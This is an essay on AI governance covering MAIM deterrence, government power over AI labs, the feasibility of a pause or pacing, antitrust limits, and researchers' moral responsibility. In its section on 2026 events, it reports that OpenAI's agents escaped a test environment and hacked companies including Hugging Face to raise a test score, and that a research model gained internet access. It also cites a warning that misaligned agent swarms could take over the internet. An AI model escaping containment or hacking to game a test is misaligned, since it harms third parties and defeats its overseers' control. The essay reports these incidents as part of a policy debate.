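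But Waltz thought conventional deterrence failed much more often than nuclear deterrence, because leaders in a conventional war could hope to win, or at least to suffer only a bearable defeat. Most of the attacks in the MAIM ladder are conventional in this sense. A corrupted training run is a nuisance that a confident lab might well risk, and the penalty becomes unmistakable only when war is already close. By then there may be little time to stop the project. MAIM also depends on the preventive attacks that Sagan feared, so a nuclear peace in which the great powers never carried one out against each other gives it little support.

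### Can Washington stop a company?

The American government spent much of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI labs. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On March 26 a federal judge in California granted the company a preliminary injunction, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

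Later rulings conflicted. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California found one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

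This dispute is only indirect evidence about MAIM. The two sides were fighting over how the Pentagon could use an existing model, not over whether Anthropic could train a new one. Anthropic also wanted more limits than the government did, while in a MAIM crisis the government would be trying to restrain a lab that wanted to go ahead. Still, the dispute shows that a frontier company may resist heavy official pressure and that the courts can take most of a year to resolve such a dispute, which might be longer than a recursion would take.

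A president facing a possible war could act first and argue in court later. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled about eight weeks later that he had no power to seize them, but the government held the mills for most of that time. An AI emergency might be over in eight weeks, so an order could work even if the courts later struck it down. The government could also cut a data center's electricity or send in federal agents.

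But it would have to do this to every leading lab. China would worry about American AI in general, so stopping the company in front would achieve little if the next one was two weeks behind. To act within days, officials would need to know where each company was doing its important training and have people who could tell whether it had stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend only light-touch legislation for AI at home, which seems unlikely to give officials that information or those people.

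Abecassis raises the one objection in these critiques that is clearly about companies. He suggests that because private firms are driving AI development, a government may be afraid that intervening would hurt its own chance of winning. In that case, the government could stop the labs but wouldn't want to.

Delaney puts the chance that China would expect superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 percent, the chance that it would then attack effectively at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 percent. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. He doesn't separately estimate the chance that the government could make the companies comply. If that chance were 70 percent, the probability of the whole sequence would fall to about 18 percent. The attacks might still delay American AI even if the government couldn't make the companies comply.

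### Can Beijing?

China's government has shown that it can stop a large technology company quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021, they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi within days of its listing in New York, and later fined the company more than a billion dollars. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that regulators had told leading technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. None of these companies would have had much hope of successfully challenging the orders in court.

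These cases support Delaney's view that China is closer to a unified actor. But they concern listings, apps and purchases, which officials can easily observe. China's rules for generative AI also focus on services that companies offer to the public. An experiment inside a lab is harder to notice, and officials in Beijing depend on company engineers to tell them what it means. City governments may also want to protect local projects. Beijing can probably stop any lab it chooses to, but it might find out too late that it needed to.

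The difference between the two countries could lead to misunderstanding. American officials would reasonably hold Beijing responsible for what a Chinese lab did. Chinese officials might likewise assume that Washington was responsible for what an American lab did, as did the military researchers who connected AlphaGo with the United States. If the American president then told Xi that a court had blocked his order to shut down a lab, Xi might take it for an excuse.

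### Attacking the lab without asking its government

China could sabotage the lab directly. A cyberattack on a data center does the same damage whether or not the president could have closed it, so the objection about companies doesn't apply to this part of MAIM. The threat alone might even deter a company, because investors may hesitate to put billions of dollars into a building that a foreign military has said it will destroy.

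Direct sabotage is much less peaceful than a threat that a government obeys. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that weakness can be an advantage in bargaining, because threatening someone who can't do what you want is pointless. If Beijing decided that Washington couldn't control its labs, it would have less reason to issue warnings and more reason to attack without warning. The early, mild steps of the MAIM ladder are useful only if somebody on the other side can respond by stopping.

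Companies would respond by protecting themselves. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want data centers in remote places and should not want labs to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what the labs are doing and sabotage them without missiles. A lab has strong commercial reasons to refuse weak security, since it would let a competitor steal the lab's most valuable product.

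Some of MAIM's critics want governments to encourage that protection. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and defend its own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make AI infrastructure more resilient, partly so that conflict doesn't disrupt American progress. Better protection suits the companies more than leaving their models exposed. But if China still feared an American superintelligence and could no longer interfere with the labs' computers, it would have to either accept the danger or bomb the data centers.

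## For whom is a pause infeasible?

Sabotage is one way to stop a rival's AI project. Another is for both sides to agree to stop, which many people in the AI industry consider impossible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that if Anthropic ever came to think otherwise, "we would stop".

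Amodei thinks his own company can stop, so when he calls a pause infeasible, he must mean infeasible for someone else. His points about benefits and safety are about whether a pause is desirable. Only his point about authoritarian states is about feasibility, and it concerns countries that might continue while others paused.

"A pause is infeasible" can mean that one company can't pause, that the American companies can't pause together, that the American government can't make them pause, or that the United States and China can't agree to pause. The main obstacle for a single company is the risk of losing its market position. Companies acting together have to consider antitrust law, and a government has to consider domestic politics. Two governments also need a way to verify what each other is doing. Showing that one of these pauses is infeasible doesn't show that the others are.

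### What each actor did in 2026

In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that it was the first frontier company to do so. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

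On September 12, after more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had petitioned for an international slowdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thought that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

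Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI development. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing meant only taking enough time to make each model safe, not halting training.

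Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the other leading labs endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. Berkowitz wondered whether they would even agree on what "slow" meant.

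By early December, the actors had endorsed a good deal more than they had done:

| Actor | Endorsed | Did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A verified pause by all leading labs, then pacing, then legislation | Brought in outside evaluators and took other voluntary steps; prepared to go public |
| OpenAI | Pacing, outside evaluators, and limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Halted some of its training for short periods; postponed its stock market listing |
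| Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI | The general direction of Amodei's essay | Signed the White House accord |
| US government | Self-regulation by the industry | Arranged the accord; agreed to talks with China |
| Chinese government | Human control of AI | Agreed to the same talks |

### One company

OpenAI's halts are the clearest evidence about what one company can do. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training. On August 18, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes that halt and a new central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

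During the September halt, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and launched a personal assistant. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions reports from the same day that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The halt lasted eleven days, which is too short to say much about a pause of a year. But a company can evidently stop training new models while still selling its existing ones, and it starts losing customers only when a competitor releases a better one.

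For a single company, then, "infeasible" means expensive, and a longer pause costs more. Investors add to that cost. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them a strong incentive not to slow down even if they wanted to. OpenAI removed some of that pressure by postponing its listing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is genuinely worried but "not worried enough to delay going public".

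Anthropic objects that pausing alone would achieve little, because another company would take the lead and the world would be no better prepared. This may well be right, but it would make pausing alone pointless, not impossible. David Sacks, formerly the White House AI czar, conflated the two when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposals were probably a bid to capture the regulators. His dare relied on the fallacy of division, since a company can sincerely want every lab to slow down and still see no use in going first.

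### All the American companies

If every leading American lab paused at once, none would lose customers to another, but Chinese labs could still catch up, and shareholders who had paid for very fast growth would get less of it. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the September endorsements, even though the companies had all called for a slowdown together. Coordination protects each company's position relative to the others but not the value of the whole industry.

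*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that antitrust law, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their good and bad effects, but they condemn a few kinds regardless of justification, including agreements to restrict output. An agreement between labs to stop developing and releasing models might count as one of these.

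The legal risk depends on how the labs organize the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other labs, which stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. There is little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if the labs sign a contract. In a middle version, each lab has a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. The commitments, notices and penalties that make a pause effective are also good evidence of an agreement.

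Safety might not be an adequate defense either. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation.

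On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how they made their case almost entirely from public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's statement that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver as proof that he knew the legal risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption as proof of intent.

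The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and American courts don't usually infer one just because competitors say or do similar things. But the suit is awkward for advocates of pacing, because the plaintiffs object to pacing. Antitrust law offers no obvious reason to treat an agreement to slow down more leniently than an agreement to stop.

Antitrust law, however, is an obstacle only to agreements between companies. Felstead points out that if Congress required labs to stop when their models reached certain thresholds, the problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. The government could also publish guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation it considers legal. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" because labs can hold safety talks without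 one. On either view, someone who says "the labs can't legally agree to pause" has given a reason for the government to act, without showing that it is unable to.

### The American government

Congress could pass such a law, and Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for one that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Amodei's November essay outlined more modest legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. The legislation would require all the companies, including his own, to do things that Anthropic had so far done voluntarily or not at all.

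The White House preferred to leave the companies in charge. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it met the leading labs in August and produced a voluntary framework, which it kept private. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its title from the president's new name for AI. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". Basu summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

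Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president's leadership. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the accord mentions future "laws or regulations", and according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

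Without that force, the evaluators may not be much of a check. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He also asks who would pay the AI evaluators, and argues that if they earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, they would soon apply for the engineers' jobs. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. This is a strong objection to relying on the accord, and to any pause or pacing that depends on evaluators.

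Domestic politics is the immediate obstacle for the American government. Some of the opposition comes from AI companies' commercial interests, and a national pause would spread their losses across the economy. Axios attributes about 40 percent of the stock market's value to expectations about AI. A pension fund that owns shares in every AI company has a stake in whether they all keep growing, regardless of which lab leads. A president who concluded that a pause would cause a recession before an election would have reason to oppose it even without any concern about China.

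Competition from China is a further obstacle to a pause, and a law binding every American lab would not remove it. Amodei wrote that American companies' lead over China limits how much the democracies can slow down. If they slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them.

Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and Chinese labs keep up their usual speed. A complete pause would use up the lead in eight months. Working at half speed would use it up in 16 months, since the American labs would fall back by half a month every month. In general, the lead lasts

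*L* / (1 − *f*)

months, where *L* is the lead in months and *f* is the new speed as a fraction of the old one. In both cases, American labs reach any given level of AI eight months later than they would have. China's pursuit limits the total delay, and the labs can take that delay as a short pause or a longer period of pacing. Amodei's argument about the lead therefore can't be a reason to accept pacing and reject a pause that costs the same amount of time.

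The calculation also shows how much his plan depends on its third step. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. The democracies can't get that much time on their own without being overtaken unless the American lead is at least a year. They might get more time than the formula gives if Chinese labs depend on copying American models, because then those labs would slow down too.

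### The United States and China

The two governments made some progress in the autumn, starting in September, when they agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

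The U.S. and China didn't quite agree on what to call the subject of their deal. The White House said that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence". But in the statements quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue". *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also kept to "AI". The difference had no practical effect, but each government was clearly describing the deal for its own audience.

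Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side explained how this would work. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. None of the announced agreements limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

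ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei had ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would be to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and setting a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

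Verification is the obstacle specific to this level. The American government can send inspectors into an American lab and punish it for lying, but it can do neither to a lab in Hangzhou. Embedded evaluators would not help much. A team from METR, the California nonprofit that Amodei suggested, might reassure Americans about Anthropic, but Beijing would be unlikely to trust its findings.

A pause is easier to define than pacing. Two governments could ban any training that uses more than a certain amount of computing power, and inspectors would then look for violations. Under pacing, inspectors would have to measure how fast each country is working. But pacing makes cheating less rewarding. If both countries promise to pause for a year and one secretly carries on, it gains a year's progress on the other, compared with six months if they had promised to work at half speed.

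### What would a speed limit measure?

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show it has adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their plan is partly a pause and partly pacing, because a lab could approach a limit at any speed but would then have to stop until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

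They suggested using perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to decide when a model had reached a limit. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a better model has a lower perplexity. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose between eight equally likely ones.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A lab can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan expected a limit on perplexity to push labs towards more of this training.

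Kaplan's criticism of perplexity is convincing, but another measure may work better. The exchange was still useful because two competing American labs had started to discuss numbers in public, though they were far from agreeing on what to measure. American and Chinese officials will find agreement even harder, since each side will suspect the other of choosing a measure that favors its own models.

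### Putnam's two-level game

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described leaders who have to negotiate abroad and at home at the same time. He divided international bargaining into two levels. At Level I, the negotiators look for a tentative agreement with each other. At Level II, each of them has to get it ratified at home. These are stages of bargaining, and not quite the levels of analysis that Waltz and Singer had in mind. Putnam counted as ratification any approval the leader needs in practice, whether it is a formal vote or the consent of a ministry, an army or an industry.

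A country's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would win approval at home. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap. Gourevitch had described how outside pressure shapes politics inside a country. Putnam wanted a theory in which the influence runs both ways, because a leader's choices in domestic politics change what is possible in international negotiations, and vice versa.

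Putnam's main case was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam argued that each government adopted policies it probably wouldn't have adopted without the summit. But foreign pressure alone wouldn't have been enough. In each country, a powerful group already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped that group win arguments at home.

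He also distinguished voluntary defection, where a leader breaks a promise because it benefits them, from involuntary defection, where a leader means to keep the promise but can't get enough domestic support to do so. The risk of involuntary defection can make a deal impossible even between leaders who trust each other.

An invented example shows how this might work for AI. Trump and Xi want a pause and are discussing how many surprise inspections each country must allow every year. One group of American senators will reject any number below 12 because they fear China would cheat. China's other leaders will reject any number above 20 because they fear spies. Anything from 12 to 20 would be acceptable in both countries.

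American labs would have to admit Chinese inspectors too, and they don't want their secrets stolen, so they persuade another group of senators to reject any number above 10. A treaty fails if 34 of the 100 senators oppose it. If each group has 34 members, no number can pass, because the other group rejects anything below 12. The companies have made the American win-set empty without taking part in the negotiations.

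A president could avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, which doesn't need two-thirds of the Senate. But he would still need legal authority to make the companies comply, and that could mean going to Congress anyway.

In Putnam's scheme, companies belong at Level II, among the groups whose approval a leader needs. In an AI agreement, governments would also be promising how those companies will behave. When the superpowers limited their missiles, each commanded its own armed forces, whereas an American president who promised a pause would need OpenAI, Google and several other private companies to comply. Involuntary defection is therefore a bigger risk here than it was in most arms control.

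The companies wouldn't all be on the same side. China wants better chips, so a deal might relax export controls in return for a verified slowdown. Nvidia might support this because it would gain from selling the chips. Anthropic wants pacing but also wants to keep export controls in place, so the deal would advance one of its aims and undermine the other. Adding an issue to a negotiation can sometimes help build a majority, but it can also lose a supporter.

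Xi may need the cooperation of the army, the ministries and local governments that have invested in AI, though he has no Senate to persuade. Putnam observed that a dictator's freedom from domestic pressure can be a disadvantage in bargaining, because he can't credibly claim that domestic opposition would block a bad deal. Trump could tell Xi that Congress insisted on more inspections, and Xi might find it harder to make a similar claim.

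As in Bonn, a deal would have a better chance if people in both countries already wanted it. American supporters include the employees who signed the petition and, for pacing at least, the heads of four labs. In September, Berkowitz saw no comparable alarm in China, though the warning in *Qiushi* two months later suggests that at least some people in the party had begun to worry. American pacing might help them, because their opponents could no longer say that Americans recommended safety only to others.

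### The case that nobody should expect a pause

Someone who thinks a pause is infeasible at every level can argue that removing one obstacle tends to reveal another. A company that won't pause alone needs an agreement with its competitors, which may be illegal. A law would solve that problem, but it would bind only companies in the United States, so the government would then need an agreement with China. That agreement would require inspections, which the labs and both governments' security services would resist. Even if both countries paused, developers elsewhere could continue, and more easily as computing got cheaper.

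The history of arms control lends this view some support. In 1972 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban on biological weapons with no inspection system, then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. A secret AI project would need far more electricity than a biological weapons laboratory, but a government could hide it among data centers that serve ordinary customers.

The same person can argue that a pause would be unwise even if it were possible. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas, so labs might make a sudden jump when the pause ended. Sick people would wait longer for treatments; Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Safety researchers also learn from new models, which a pause would delay. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time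 to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology.

The argument that researchers need newer models to study is weaker now, by Amodei's own account. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If he is right, researchers would have plenty to study during a pause of several months. The argument that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities is stronger, but it depends on what a government does about chips during the pause and how gradually it lets training resume.

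Martin gives another reason for preferring pacing. He describes a fatalistic view in the industry that someone will eventually invent any technology that can exist, so an indefinite pause isn't practical. But a six-month pause only has to last long enough to be useful, and the fatalist has no particular reason to think that it couldn't.

### "No one can stop alone"

Much of the evidence that a pause is infeasible shows only that no one can stop alone. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. No lab did. Felstead argues that none could be confident the others would follow. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which "any lab or country that slows alone" risks defeat. If that is right, each has a reason to want a joint agreement, and it would be a fallacy of composition to conclude that they can't stop together.

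In a 1973 essay, the economist Thomas Schelling used the example of ice hockey helmets. Players knew that helmets prevented serious injuries, but most wouldn't wear one while their opponents played without. They could still sensibly want a rule that made everyone wear one. If you had asked each player whether he would wear a helmet tomorrow, you would have learned almost nothing about whether the players would accept the rule.

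Anthropic's offer in June took the same form: it expected to pause if the other leading developers verifiably did. If every lab sincerely made this offer, they could all pause together, even though none would pause alone.

Scientists have managed to pause research at least once. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers around the world to put off certain experiments in combining DNA from different organisms. Researchers held off until a conference at Asilomar, California, worked out safety rules in February 1975. No government had ordered them to stop, and nobody inspected their laboratories. But they had far less money at stake than the AI labs have, and no one thought that a few months' lead would decide which country dominated the world.

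A hockey league can penalize players who break its rules, but no authority can do the same to the United States and China. The analogy therefore works well for companies within one country, which their government can penalize, but less well for the two governments. Governments have to rely partly on inspections to catch each other's violations.

Private ownership doesn't make such inspections impossible. Under the missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, Soviet inspectors spent 13 years outside the gates of a missile plant in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules, and Americans did the same at a plant in Votkinsk. Their job was easier than AI inspectors' would be, because a missile is large and has to leave by the gate, while a model can be sent over a network. But for decades before the treaty, Soviet leaders had rejected inspections on their territory as spying,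 and most American officials had expected them to continue.

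## Does one researcher or one company make a difference if the race goes on without them?

Governments can negotiate inspections and companies can let in outside evaluators, but a researcher at a frontier company has fewer options. She can take a job, turn it down, quit or sign a petition, and AI may well develop at much the same pace whatever she does. Many people in her position reason that if they don't do the work, someone else will. This argument depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person or company did not.

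The researcher argues from a premise about the whole system, that it will carry on without her, to a conclusion about herself, that she does nothing wrong by taking part. To connect them, she needs the factual claim that her substitute would do the work as well and as soon and that nothing else would change. She also needs the moral claim that an act can't be wrong if it makes no difference, which could be false even if the factual claim is true.

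Her critics can slip in the opposite direction, into a fallacy of division. Even if the race as a whole is likely to end in disaster, it doesn't follow that each person working on it makes disaster much more likely.

Companies use a stronger version of the argument. A lab that says "if we stop, someone less careful will take the lead" is claiming that the world would be worse off without it.

### Glover's weapons scientist

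In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he didn't. Glover noticed that a hired killer could say the same. Few people would accept this excuse from a killer, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it surprisingly hard to refute.

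Glover separated the claim that an act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. Against the first, he imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, however small. So a researcher whose work brings superintelligence one day closer can't count her contribution as zero, even if nobody would notice the difference.

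This reply doesn't answer the weapons scientist, who says the weapon would be ready on the same day without him. Glover didn't think it helped to ask him, as some people would, what would happen if everyone did as he does. As the philosopher David Lyons had argued, a full description of what the scientist does has to mention that a substitute is waiting. If every scientist with a waiting substitute took such a job, the result would be the same as if the substitutes had taken the jobs.

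Glover added that leaving other people's behavior out of the description can be dangerous, as a state that disarmed alone might discover.

### A hundred posts and thirty substitutes

In a hypothetical field, 100 people hold the key posts and another 30 are qualified to replace them. Anyone who leaves is replaced until the substitutes run out.

| People who leave | Posts left empty | Effect of one more departure |
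| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 29 | 0 | None |
| 30 | 0 | One more empty post |
| 50 | 20 | One more empty post |

Each of the 100 can truthfully say that the field would replace her if only she left. But if 50 leave, 20 posts stay empty, so it would be a fallacy of composition to conclude that the field could replace them all.

Whether a person can be replaced also depends on what others do. Someone who leaves by herself changes nothing, but if 49 others leave too, her departure adds one more empty post. Glover thought this seemed paradoxical only to people who assume that an act's usefulness never depends on how others behave.

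She usually won't know how many others will leave. If she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that at least 30 will, her departure leaves a twentieth of a post empty on average. The philosopher Shelly Kagan defended this kind of reasoning in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) with the example of a butcher who orders chickens 25 at a time. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more chickens, so each purchase kills one chicken on average. The philosopher Mark Budolfson replied that real supply chains have a lot of slack, and customers may have good reason to think they are nowhere near triggering an order.

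The 30 substitutes provide this kind of slack. If two people leave in a typical year, the chance that a particular departure will empty a post is practically zero, and averaging over the possible outcomes doesn't make its expected effect significant. But someone who persuades her colleagues to leave with her can raise that chance.

Real substitutes also differ from the people they replace. If each is 10 percent less productive, every departure reduces the field's output by a tenth of one researcher's work, even while substitutes are available. Substitutes may also have to leave other jobs, perhaps at a rival lab. On the other hand, high salaries attract newcomers, so a field with 30 substitutes today might have 60 in a few years. Whether a researcher is replaceable depends on how good the next candidate is and how long it would take to hire them, and the answers will differ a lot between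 a famous scientist and a new graduate.

### What else changes when someone refuses

Glover answered that the weapons scientist had forgotten the side effects of refusing. If he refuses the job, he can look for more useful research, which his substitute might not have done without the weapons job. His refusal may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he took the job and criticized the research anyway, he would look like a hypocrite.

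Some side effects of an act lead more people to do the same. Glover called these spirals, and gave the example of a small political party whose votes persuade more people that it is worth voting for. Similarly, one resignation can make the next one easier. But nobody can tell in advance how many resignations it takes to start a spiral, or whether one will start at all.

He admitted that side effects don't always count against taking the job. The scientist might have little influence, a large family to support and no other offers. A safety-minded researcher at a frontier company might likewise do more good by staying, if her replacement would care less about safety and her colleagues listen to her. This reason to stay depends on her not being fully replaceable.

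### Making a difference and being responsible

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit questioned the moral half of the argument. Suppose two people shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether the man died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The people who do the harm together are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

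Parfit's principle is harder to apply to the 100 posts. It would take 31 departures to leave one post empty, but any 31 people would do, so no particular person clearly belongs to the group. The principle can explain why someone might act wrongly without making a difference, but it doesn't determine which of the 100 ought to leave.

Parfit also showed that replaceability can be a good reason for a decision. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. You are one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people by going elsewhere. You should go and save the ten, because the miners will live either way. If you counted your share of the rescue as 25 lives, you would wrongly stay. Similarly, a researcher choosing between useful jobs should prefer the one that nobody else would do.

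The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz offers another account of responsibility in *Complicity* (2000). His example is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which no single bomber crew made much difference to the destruction. He holds the crews accountable because each intentionally took part in what they did together. On his view, a researcher who trains frontier models is accountable for more of what the lab does than someone who sells it office furniture, even if the lab could replace either as easily as the other.

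Glover was wary of putting too much weight on one's own part in a harm. In a story by Bernard Williams, a traveler finds soldiers about to shoot 20 captives. If he shoots one, the soldiers will free the other 19. Williams thought it mattered that the traveler would do the killing himself, so the right answer wasn't obvious. Glover replied that refusing would keep the traveler's hands clean but let 19 people die whom he could have saved. He suspected that people confuse judging an act with judging the person who does it, since we can admire someone's horror of killing and still think it led him to the wrong decision.

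Not taking part may also be unfair. Glover saw nothing unfair in skipping a vote that wouldn't matter, because it doesn't add to anyone else's work, whereas if one of eight people pushing a car stops, the others have to push harder. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on his paper, points out that someone who cares about fairness may think it wrong not to do your part even when that burdens nobody. On that view, a researcher who is glad that her colleagues signed a petition needs a reason not to sign it herself, even if one more name would make no difference.

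### Anthropic's "Race to the Top"

A frontier company can't easily claim to make no difference, and Amodei doesn't claim this for Anthropic. He argues that a careful company can reduce the risk from the whole industry "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which other labs adopt the careful company's published safety techniques and match its practices to compete for staff.

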